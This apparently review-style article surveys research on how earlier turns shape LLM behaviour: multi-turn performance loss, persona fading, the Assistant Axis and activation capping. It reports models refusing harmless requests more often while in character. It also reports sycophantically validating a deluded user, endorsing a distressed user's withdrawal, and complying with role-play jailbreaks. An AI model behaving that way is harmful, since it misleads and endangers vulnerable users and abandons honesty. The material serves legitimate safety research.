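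Laban and colleagues found that models performed 39% worse on average when the user revealed a task gradually instead of all at once. Listing the same pieces in a single message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models became less consistent as well as less capable. Across ten runs of every task, a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) were only 16% worse in the gradual version, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. The researchers also varied the number of pieces for two models, and two messages were enough to cause the problem in both.

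A further test shows that the earlier conversation caused part of the drop in scores. At the end of the gradual version, the simulated user listed all the pieces again in one message. On four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 76.6 out of 100. Given the same list with no earlier conversation, the model scored 90.9, about 14 points higher.

The two reasoning models here (o3 and DeepSeek-R1) did no better than the rest, unlike the thinking models in the addition task. Laban and colleagues point out that the reasoning models' replies were a third longer, and that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions about what the user wanted. The tasks also differ, because the addition task gives the model everything it needs from the start, so it can ignore its old answers, while here it has to gather the facts from earlier messages and keep them apart from its own guesses.

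Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the newer ones still have the problem, but to a lesser degree. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the loss was 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. In September 2026, Li and colleagues measured the gap on the same six kinds of task, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o.

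### Are the model's own replies to blame?

Models do worse when a user gives them a problem gradually instead of in a single message, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* that the model's own earlier replies cause this loss. The loss alone doesn't show that, because gradual conversations differ from single messages in several ways. The paper defines contextual inertia as a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning even after the user has added to the facts or corrected them. The researchers took conversations that ended in a wrong answer, on problems the model usually solved when it got everything at once, and had GPT-4o judge where each failure began. GPT-4o traced 70 to 90% of the failures to wrong or misleading earlier replies, and the rest to new mistakes in the last reply.

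GPT-4o also rated how closely each final answer resembled the reply before it. The resemblance was usually strong. It was about as strong in conversations that ended badly, where the earlier reply was leading the model astray, as in those that ended well. Some resemblance is natural when both replies work on the same problem. Both findings rely on another model's reading of the transcripts, and neither came from changing a reply to see what would happen.

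Chen and colleagues then tried to train the inertia away with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several replies and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. They used only conversations in which the model did worse than when it got the full problem at once. The reward for a final reply was

R = V + S/G

Here V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and G is the number of replies in the group. S is the typical per-token probability the original model would have given this reply if it had seen all the facts in one message. The model thus learns to answer as though the conversation had been a single clear request.

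Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 85.7% on maths problems revealed bit by bit, and from 66.9% to 82.2% on problems where the user corrected false facts. Much of this gain came from practice on such conversations, since rewarding correct answers alone gave 80.3% and 83.6%. The extra reward term helped more in Qwen3-4B, where accuracy on gradually revealed maths problems rose from 77.2% to 83.9% with the ordinary reward and to 90.3% with the extra term. After training, the final answers still resembled good earlier replies but resembled bad ones less than before.

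*Found in Conversation* (2026) used a different method, which included training Llama 3.1 8B to wait for the full task before answering, and raised the model's accuracy from 44.7% to 71.7%. This suggests that training can reduce this kind of carryover. However, both methods use the model's answer to the complete problem as a guide, and it isn't obvious what could serve as the guide in a long story or a friendship.

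Li and colleagues' editing experiments directly test how the model's own replies affect its later performance. When they replaced all of those replies with "Acknowledged", the average score rose slightly, but many individual results changed. On pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these results would probably have changed in a rerun without the edit.

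When the researchers replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, at least one replacement improved the result in 151 of 237 cases. In 100 of those, more than one replacement helped, so there was often no single reply where things went wrong. With about six replacements per conversation, some of the improvements must be due to chance. The distance between the edited reply and the final request had almost no relation to the effect (a correlation of −0.005), whereas in the refusal and sycophancy data the latest reply mattered most. A possible reason is that a wrong assumption can stay in use for the rest of a task, while a refusal may have little influence beyond the next answer.

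Something similar happens in ordinary chats. Huang and colleagues had a second model check 150 real conversations for signs that GPT-5.2 was relying too heavily on its earlier replies, and the second model flagged 14% of the new replies. In the flagged replies, GPT-5.2 most often continued an earlier task or storyline although the user had asked for something else. In one story, it confused a new location with the old one. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 flagged cases that they tested. This rules out length alone as the cause, but the replacement also removed any mistakes that GPT-5.2 could have carried over. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it.

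### When repetition helps

Removing earlier replies turned 195 successes into failures, which shows that those replies often contain something useful. Without them, coding scores fell by 0.133 on average, and DeepSeek V3.2's scores fell by 0.149 across all tasks. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that deleting the record of an error can also backfire for AI agents, which act on files or websites, if the error has already changed something outside the conversation.

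A model's tendency to repeat what it has done can protect people, most clearly when it has refused a request. If a model has just declined to explain how to hurt someone and the user rewords the request, a tendency to decline again is useful. But the same tendency can also make the model refuse when the user's next question is harmless or is a real request for help.

A model that has just complied also tends to comply again. For the same question, Llama was 5 to 17 percentage points less likely to refuse if it hadn't refused just before, so a user who gets one harmful answer may find the next a little easier to get. The refusal data may understate this risk, because Simhi and colleagues opened every conversation in those sets with a ready-made example of the assistant refusing. They didn't test conversations that opened with the assistant complying.

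## Does a character assigned at the start fade or take hold?

Characters assigned by a system prompt mostly fade. The replies move back towards the default assistant, sometimes within ten exchanges, and faster when the user wants help with everyday tasks than when the conversation is about the character. Most of this evidence comes from scripted or simulated conversations, and much less comes from role-play in which a real person writes half of the story.

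### The same questions after ten lengths of conversation

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models: six open ones from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron families, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system prompt cast each model as one of eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat and the murderous computer HAL 9000. It also told the model never to reveal that it was an AI, even if asked. For comparison, each model went through the same dialogues with no assigned character.

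Every dialogue had 102 rounds, each with a user message and a reply. In the character-centred dialogues, the user asked interview questions written by GPT-4o on topics such as childhood memories and favourite books. In the task-oriented ones, the user sent requests from real chats, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers generated each dialogue twice, with the user's messages in a different order each time.

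They then cut the dialogues at ten points and put test questions after each cut. The cuts came at

k_i = ⌊i × 102 / 9⌋, for i = 0, 1, …, 9

which gives histories of 0, 11, 22, 34 rounds and so on, up to 102.

This design separates the length of a conversation from its content. In an ordinary transcript, the hundredth reply may be less in character than the first only because the hundredth question offered less opportunity to show the character. Here the model gets an identical question after 0, 11 or 102 rounds, so the question can't explain a change. Comparing the two kinds of dialogue at the same length shows whether content matters, and the runs without a character show how a long conversation affects the model in general. The differences between the two kinds remained when the researchers matched them by number of tokens. No dialogue exceeded a model's input limit (the closest came to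 96,000 tokens out of 131,000), so the character description was still in the input at the end.

### How the characters faded

| Measure | Character-centred dialogues | Task-oriented dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and staying in character, rated in the dialogue itself | Clearly worse only in the final rounds | Worse from round 7, with no recovery |
| Answers to test questions about the character | Worse at every length after 0 | Worse at every length after 0 |
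| Personality | Closer to the default model | Closer still to the default model |
| Refusing harmful requests | Rises most | Rises |
| Refusing harmless requests | Rises | Falls |

The first row uses the dialogue's own replies, where the questions change from round to round. The other rows use the fixed test questions, so they are better evidence that the dialogue's length matters.

The characters faded into the ordinary assistant rather than into incoherence. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured personality by asking the models 44 open questions about five broad traits, such as extraversion, and comparing the results with reference values for each character. As the dialogues went on, the results moved away from those values and towards the ones the models gave with no character. The researchers also looked for word patterns that distinguished answers given with a character from answers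 given without one, such as "Gaston" with "fights" in the first and "As an AI" in the second. They found 41% fewer of these patterns after the full dialogues than at the start (95% confidence interval 36.5 to 45.7%).

Characters faded less in larger models. Across three size classes, each step up reduced the loss on questions about the character by about 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 23). Even the largest models showed some fading.

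The character lasted longer in the interviews but didn't get stronger. In-context learning is consistent with the longer duration, but on its own it would also predict strengthening, since a hundred replies in Gaston's voice should make the next one more like Gaston. In the task-oriented dialogues, the history may also have counted as evidence for the assistant character, because a shortbread recipe from Gaston is still mostly a shortbread recipe. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the character description until the model returns to its habits from training, though they didn't test this. Whatever the cause, the results show that a long role-play doesn't always draw a model deeper into its role.

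Models playing a character also usually followed instructions less well than the same models without one. On a test where a program checks whether the reply meets exact requirements, the gap persisted through most of the conversation. On general instructions, the gap narrowed as the characters faded, but the evidence for this is weak. A language model judged which of two answers was better, and its choice matched a human rater's only 58% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The same model's judgements matched the human's on 98% of refusals, so the safety results are much more reliable.

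### Safer with time, but quicker to refuse

With no earlier conversation, models in character complied with harmful requests more often than the default model did. They became safer as the dialogue went on, and in long conversations they refused at least as often as the default. For example, when Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, was asked at the start about the most painful way to kill someone, it began to answer, but after 102 rounds of interview it refused outright.

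In the character-centred dialogues, the models also refused harmless requests more often as the dialogues went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first helped to stage a massacre for a television show but later refused. A return to the model's default behaviour can't fully explain this, because the default model refused fewer harmless requests than the characters did. Some refusals were in character. When asked for Minnie Mouse's address, Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, said it was not "some Disney character's personal assistant". Without a character, it explained that Minnie lives in a cartoon world.

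This suggests that developers should test a new character's safety in its first few replies as well as late in a conversation. But every harmful question in these tests came without build-up. The model might answer differently if a story led up to the same request over fifty turns.

### Drift within eight rounds

The earlier report that LLaMA-2-70B drifts within eight rounds of chat with itself comes from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had two copies of a model talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to be joyful and another to reply only in French. At each round, they replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that estimates whether a text is French.

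In 200 conversations, LLaMA-2-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's, which it had never seen, presumably by picking up the pattern from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score on the same measure still fell by 10%. Only one of the five categories of prompt described a character. The others covered things like languages, answer formats and facts to remember.

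Li, Liu and colleagues proposed the dilution of attention described earlier as the cause. In the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, the prompt's share of attention stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have shrunk smoothly with every new token. The researchers argue that a model's own text stays close to what its prompt set up, whereas the other speaker brings in new material that competes with the prompt. The attention measurements they show come from a single attention head, one part of the network, in 12 conversations.

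They also tried raising the prompt's share of attention directly. If the share is π, their method replaces it with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention on everything else to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its prompt better but scored lower on a test of general knowledge. This shows that attention to the prompt affects how well a model follows it, but not that falling attention caused the original drift. Li, Liu and colleagues call that explanation a hypothesis and say they had only seen falling attention and drift occur together.

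Later work has confirmed that characters fade but has qualified earlier claims about how fast and why. Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out that when two models talk to each other, the effect of length is mixed up with the effect of the partner. They removed the partner's influence by using fixed user messages, and the characters still faded, though in the interviews this took far longer than eight rounds. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) still list attention decay as a hypothesis, alongside two other possible explanations from recent research. Transformers may be poor at suppressing competing text, and sycophancy may pull models away from characters who behave in socially unexpected ways. They tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found drift over 28 turns. Reminders of the character slowed the drift but didn't stop it.

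### Is the character lost or just less visible?

A model can keep describing its character in the same way while acting less like it. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) assigned seven models personas with different levels of ADHD symptoms and had them chat with a neutral listener for 18 turns. Three of the seven models also rated the symptoms visible in the conversation on a scale from 0 to 36. Between turns 6 and 18, the ratings fell by 3.5 points for personas with strong symptoms and by 2.4 for those with moderate ones. When the models filled in a questionnaire about themselves, their average scores changed by 0.2 points or less. The fall in visible symptoms also varied by model, and for personas with strong symptoms it was 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

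One possible reason is that the conversation moved on to subjects where the symptoms had no occasion to appear. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), by the same team, tested this with five models playing students over nine exchanges. In open conversation, the visible symptoms of the strong personas fell by 4.0 points. When the partner kept asking set questions about lectures, group work and homework, they fell by only 0.1. The researchers caution that such questions may simply bring the symptoms up again each time, so a steady score doesn't prove that the persona is steadier.

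Fewer chances to show the character can't fully explain the fading that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found, because their test questions gave the same chance at every conversation length. Their models' answers to personality questions also drifted, while answers to the ADHD questionnaires stayed steady. Their conversations were much longer, most of their models were smaller, and the models had to answer in their own words instead of choosing ratings. Any of these could account for the difference.

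In an AI agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the instruction disappeared altogether after the first message of a session because a software quirk stopped the persona prompt from being sent again. Fraile Navarro (2026) recreated the fault in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* When the software re-sent the prompt with every message, the persona held in all 20 sessions. When it did not, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong after 1 to 15 automated check-ins, typically with the agent treating Paul as someone else. All ten sessions with only one check-in failed, so longer runs could not raise the failure rate.

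The conversation history could sometimes replace the missing prompt. When the agent had just had a conversation with a person that was rich in details of the persona, it did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. The character lasted for at least one reply after its instruction was gone, which is a modest form of lock-in. But an agent could sound normal without still being in character. In another test, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had gone wrong and then seemed to recover, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose prompt had stayed in place. These experiments used one model and one persona, so the exact rates may not apply to others.

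### Real users and stories that develop

The dialogues in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study differ from real role-play in ways that could matter a great deal. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so they never responded to what the character said. No one was invested in the story, the plot didn't escalate, and the model had no stored memory like that used by companion apps. A question like "What is your favourite food or cuisine?" also gives Gaston far less reason to stay in character than a continuing story gives a lover in a besieged city.

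In a story, change can also be good. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) criticises existing role-play tests for comparing characters with a fixed profile, when a character's relationships and feelings should develop with the plot. Such a test could count growth as fading. I don't think this undermines the results above, because an interview or a recipe request gives Lestat no reason to turn into a polite assistant. But the problem would be serious for anyone who used the same scores on a long romance.

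Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, collected 5,133 messages from five volunteers who chatted with characters of their choice. In one experiment, they took five of these conversations, each more than 20 turns long, and rewrote the character's earlier replies to be better or worse while keeping the user's messages and the plot the same. Four models then continued the conversations. Better earlier replies raised the quality of the new ones by 0.21 on a five-point scale, and worse ones lowered it by 0.13. Earlier replies therefore affected later ones, but the effect was small, and it concerned the quality of the writing rather than whether the model stayed in character. The main comparison of 16 models replaced the volunteers with simulators trained on the volunteers' messages and scored whole sessions, so it doesn't show whether characters fade as a session gets longer.

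MiniMax, which runs the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, tested longer stories in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*. Models played both the character and the user for 100 turns in scenarios with a developing plot. Most models wrote noticeably worse after turn 20, and their replies kept getting longer. MiniMax says that repetition and formatting faults spread through in-context learning while overall quality declined. It ranked its own model first, so the comparison between companies deserves some scepticism.

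MiniMax also reports that when it replaced the model behind characters people had known for a long time, some users felt that the character's voice had changed, complained on social media or switched back to the old version. This happened even when the new model was better by the company's measures. Users can therefore remain attached to a character even when the model's portrayal of it changes.

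## Which conversations draw a model out of its assistant persona?

Models tend to leave the assistant persona when users confide emotional troubles or press them about the nature of AI. Coding and most help with writing keep them close to it. This drift happens without anyone assigning the model a character, unlike in the studies where models told to play Gaston or Lestat moved back towards the assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured the drift inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

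### Finding the assistant inside the model

Lu and colleagues treated a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for the text so far, as points in a space and looked for the region where the model acts as the assistant. They wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered the questions as itself and then as each of 275 characters, such as an editor or a ghost, with five system prompts per character. A second model judged how fully the first played its role in each reply.

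Averaging the activations over a set of replies gives one point for the default assistant and one for each character that the model fully played. The Assistant Axis is the difference between them:

v = (average for default replies) − (average across the characters)

So v points from role-play towards the assistant. The researchers measure how far a new reply's activations lie along v. A high value means the model is close to its default state, and a low value means it is closer to playing someone else.

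This subtraction would produce a direction from any data, so the researchers checked v in two ways. First, they found the direction along which the characters differ most, without using the default replies. It was similar to v in all three models, with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. Second, they pushed the models' activations along v to see whether behaviour changed. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When pushed away from the assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often led to mystical, theatrical prose.

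### Four kinds of conversation

For the drift experiment, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. They wrote five user profiles for each area and gave each profile 20 topics, for 100 conversations per area. One therapy profile was a perfectionist graduate student who freezes when an advisor gives minor feedback. Conversations ran for up to 15 turns, where a turn is a user message and its reply. The tested models had no system prompt. The researchers repeated the experiment with each of three models as the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), in case one had a peculiar style.

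In coding and writing conversations, the models mostly stayed in the assistant's range. In therapy and philosophy conversations they ended much further outside it, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted more in philosophy than in therapy. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice.

The researchers then grouped the user messages by meaning and picked out the groups that came before the most and least assistant-like replies.

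| Messages followed by drift | Messages that keep the model near the assistant |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on its own workings | Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist |
| Demanding to know what its experience is like | Technical questions |
| Asking for writing in a specific personal voice | Requests to edit or tighten a text |
| Disclosing emotional vulnerability | Practical how-to questions |

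The simulated users may have pushed harder than most people would, because their instructions said the purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in the other model. Lu and colleagues had people check the transcripts for naturalness but acknowledge that a study with real users is still missing. The three models are also older and smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none reasoned before answering.

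### Does distance from the assistant mean harm?

A model that has left the assistant persona isn't necessarily dangerous. To see how often it is, Lu and colleagues ran a separate test with two-turn conversations. The model first took on one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. It then got a harmful question, for example about carrying out a ransomware attack. The researchers combined 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful questions and compared how far the model was from the assistant persona in its first reply with how often its second reply was harmful.

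The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more harmful replies followed, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harm. Position accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation in harm (the square of the correlation). The role also matters a great deal. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies.

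These results come from roles that the researchers assigned, not from conversations that drifted on their own. The role instruction was still in the input when the harmful question arrived, so it could have caused both the distance in the first reply and the harm in the second. The correlation is a reason to watch a model's position, but it doesn't show that a slow drift of the same size would be as harmful.

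### The latest message or the whole conversation?

Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message is enough to predict most of the model's position on the axis, even though the graphs of therapy and philosophy conversations look like path dependence, with the model moving further from the assistant as the talk goes on. They turned each of about 15,000 user messages into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fitted a regression to predict the next reply's position. The messages explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, without any information about earlier turns. They explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

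Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends most strongly on the user's latest message, not on where the model was before. This result is strong evidence against a steady drift in which the user's next message hardly matters. Any effects of history that leave no trace in the latest message must fit into the remaining 23 to 47%, together with chance and whatever the embedding misses.

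The latest message predicts the change in position poorly, but this is not evidence for path dependence, because a model with no memory could produce the same result. Suppose that each message sets the position afresh and explains 65% of its variation. The change between two replies then depends on two messages, but the regression includes only the second. If the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.5, as they easily might within one conversation, the latest message would explain only about 12% of the variation in the change. The low figure also adds little to the case against path dependence.

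The high figure has its own weakness. Lu and colleagues note that the user's message depends on the earlier conversation. Someone who writes "you're still hedging" is replying to a model that has hedged. A message about hands shaking in a pottery class also reveals that this is a therapy conversation, and the data mixed all four areas. Even if the model's position depended entirely on the kind of conversation, the latest message would still predict it well, because the message usually shows what kind it is. The regression also didn't include the model's previous position, so it can't show how much that would have improved the prediction.

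One of the paper's case studies gives evidence both for and against the message account. Qwen's position fell when the user's first message told it to act as a broker of inside information. Its position later dropped when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, as the account predicts. But Qwen returned to the assistant's range only after several explanations. There, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of its attempts.

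The better test keeps the last message the same and changes what came before it. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with 57 real sessions between people and coding agents, a few of them for research or writing. They copied a session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question such as its favourite programming language, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. A model typically said it had no preferences after the filler, but was more likely to name Python and explain why after a real session.

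A judge model scored how assistant-like the answers were, from 0 to 3. Real sessions lowered the average score by 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, but by only 0.01 for GPT-6. The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. For Sonnet 5, the combined estimate from five judges was 0.037, and some judges' scores rose while others' fell. Still, the open model Qwen3-32B showed the effect in all 57 sessions, so the same question can get a different kind of answer depending on the earlier conversation.

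The order of that history seems to matter little. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work changed the answers about as much as the real history did, and the effect was already present at the first point measured. In Page's terms, the answers seem to depend on what the history contains and not on its sequence. The results also suggest that coding is less neutral than the axis measurements imply. Lu and colleagues measured the model while it was coding, when a personal answer would have been out of place, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards.

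*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot on emotional conversations. The paper first identifies internal features that are active when a model speaks as an immersed character and mostly inactive when it speaks as the assistant. A simulated user then opened with one of 12 emotional messages and kept up the mood for ten exchanges. In Gemma-3-4B, the feature was strongly active from the first reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, it started at zero, reached the usual level for role-play by the fourth reply and then levelled off. With 12 neutral openings, it stayed near zero in both models.

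The first emotional turn had no effect on Llama alone, so its later climb is what we would expect if the effects of a few such turns add up. But the simulated user was replying to Llama and may have become more intense, so the pilot has the same problem as the regression. The pilot does show that two models can enter a similar state at very different speeds. In three of the conversations, Llama kept repeating safety refusals even with the feature active.

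### Keeping the model in range

If drift is movement along a direction, a developer can block the movement. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. At each token, it changes the activations h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 10. If the position is 12, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and brings the position up to 10. The formula changes the activations only along v.

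This cap is a lower limit, despite its name. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls the same operation a floor and uses "cap" for an upper limit. It applies both limits to a model's reasoning to make the model less likely to game its tasks.

Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers at once, and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their original data, which is close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. The cap therefore probably also nudges some replies that haven't drifted.

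The researchers measured harm with 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, here by casting it as a character who would comply. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. (Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, says "roughly 50%" in its summary.) After a 60% cut, a model that had complied 80% of the time would still comply 32% of the time. Scores on instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly. The researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, so the results may be a little optimistic.

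### Replaying conversations that went wrong

The jailbreaks were deliberate attacks. The evidence on unintended drift consists of three case studies in which a person or another model played the user. Lu and colleagues replayed each conversation with the same user messages and with capping on from the start.

In the first, the user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness, much as some real users have. Qwen hedged at first, but its position fell as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned their family was worried, Qwen told the user they were not losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer. With capping, Qwen kept hedging and encouraged healthier behaviour.

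In another conversation with Qwen, the user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be there forever, supported the withdrawal and missed a possible allusion to suicide. The capped version was still supportive but suggested that the user connect with others.

The third user grew attached to Llama, whose replies were cautious at first but later described their relationship as special. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama's reply endorsed the idea. With capping, its replies treated the messages as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues claim only that the original replies were clearly inappropriate, not that the capped ones are the best way to handle such a situation.

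These replays show that capping can change what a model writes in response to the same words, but not what would have happened to the user. Someone who had received the more careful replies might have calmed down, argued or left, but the replayed user keeps writing as if the model had encouraged them. Capping was also on from the first message, so the replays test only prevention, not whether capping could rescue a conversation that already contains thirty harmful replies.

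Some evidence also suggests that restoring a model's position on the axis doesn't always restore its behaviour. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen3-32B's activations back along the axis after a coding session. The position recovered, but the model's answers to their personal questions became slightly less assistant-like (by 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 3). This suggests that the axis misses part of what people notice when a model seems out of character. It isn't a failed replication, because they pushed at only one layer and didn't use capping.

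### From English to other languages, and from research to products

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Their English version nearly matched the published one, with a similarity of 0.964, where 1 means the same direction. The other languages ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and those with less text on the web tended to match less well. Pushing the model towards the assistant still reduced harmful answers to a role-play jailbreak, from 51% to 23% across nine languages.

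The capping threshold is a bigger problem. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary assistant state was below the threshold calibrated in English, so applying that threshold would alter normal replies in Swahili or Spanish. Yoo and colleagues didn't test how the replies would change, but they suggest that each language may need its own threshold.

Capping requires access to a model's activations, to read and change them while the model runs. The company that hosts a model has this access, as does anyone who runs an open model, but a developer who builds a companion app on a commercial model through its ordinary interface doesn't. Neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary reports using capping in a deployed product. Lu and colleagues describe putting it into production as an open challenge, and Anthropic offers a research demo where people can compare capped and uncapped replies.

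A role-play service would face a further difficulty, because its users want the model to leave the assistant persona. Encouragingly, capped Qwen still agreed to play the information broker while steering the user towards legal alternatives. But none of the four capability tests involved sustaining a character or writing fiction, so it is unknown how much capping would weaken the model's portrayal of a harmless villain or its writing of a tragic romance. A model can apparently keep some of the assistant's habits while speaking as a character. Danilov and colleagues found that four role-played characters, including a dog and a factory robot, kept many of the assistant's internal features. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of each character's replies, although readily validating feelings is not always the safest response.

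## Does the hold of earlier turns grow with length?

In most experiments so far, the hold of earlier turns does not grow with length. Their effect tends to build mostly within the first few exchanges, then levels off or fades. The main exception is work in which the model has to keep track of changing facts. However, most of these experiments measure how a model behaves after a long conversation, not how hard it is to redirect, and the toy example of accumulating evidence showed that the two don't always change together.

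### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, treat drift as a distance. At each turn, they compare the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which has the same conversation and the user's original goal in its input. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They describe its course with a recurrence:

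D_(t+1) = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

D_t is the divergence at turn t, and g_t(D_t) is the systematic change, for instance from imperfect memory. The random part, η_t, is never larger than ε in either direction, and δ_t is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If g_t pushes high values down and low values up, the divergence settles around a level D*, where the expected change is zero. Dongre and colleagues call this a context equilibrium, and they derive a bound on the distance from it:

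|D_t − D*| ≤ λ^t |D_0 − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that survives each turn, and δ̄ is the average strength of the corrections. Suppose λ is 0.5, ε is 1 and nobody sends reminders. A conversation that starts 16 units from its equilibrium is then within 3 units of it after four turns (16 × 0.5⁴ + 2). The starting gap contributes 1 of those units, which halves with each further turn, and noise contributes up to 2.

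The bound can't hold when reminders are stronger than the noise. The last term is then negative, so the right side eventually drops below zero, but an absolute value can't be negative. Dongre and colleagues present the formula as an aid to interpretation, not as a universal result, and the evidence for levelling off has to come from their experiments.

In one experiment, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone while, over eight exchanges, the user asked for a more conversational style, then a personal anecdote, and so on. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated within a band and did not climb. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered their average divergence by 6–12% and raised a judge model's ratings of how well they kept to their goal and profile from 2.7–2.9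 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

The researchers tested for a pull towards equilibrium by fitting the line ΔD = a + bD to the change in D at each turn. A negative slope b means that high values of D tend to fall, and the estimated equilibrium is −a/b.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 |
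| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |

These slopes are weaker evidence than they look. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the slope would be −1. The slopes for LLaMA-3.1-70B are almost exactly −1, so they give no sign of a force acting from one turn to the next. Taken literally, the slope of −2.44 means that each departure from equilibrium leads to a larger one in the opposite direction instead of settling, but this slope is probably noise from very short runs. Reminders also slightly raised the estimated equilibrium of LLaMA-3.1-70B.

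So the divergence didn't grow over a handful of exchanges, but slow growth might not show up in so few. *StateWise* (2026) reports a decline that had not levelled off after eight turns. The share of current rules that a model followed fell from 89% to 65%, dropping by about 4.5 percentage points per turn at first and about 3 near the end. The model relapsed into rules that the user had withdrawn 9 to 13% of the time, with no trend, so the pull of old instructions stayed about the same while current ones lost force.

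In their 28-turn persona conversations, Leins and colleagues tested reminders adapted from Dongre and colleagues. Re-sending the full character description reduced the rate of drift by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27%. So reminders slow drift in newer models too, whether or not drift reaches an equilibrium.

### A relationship that persists without deepening

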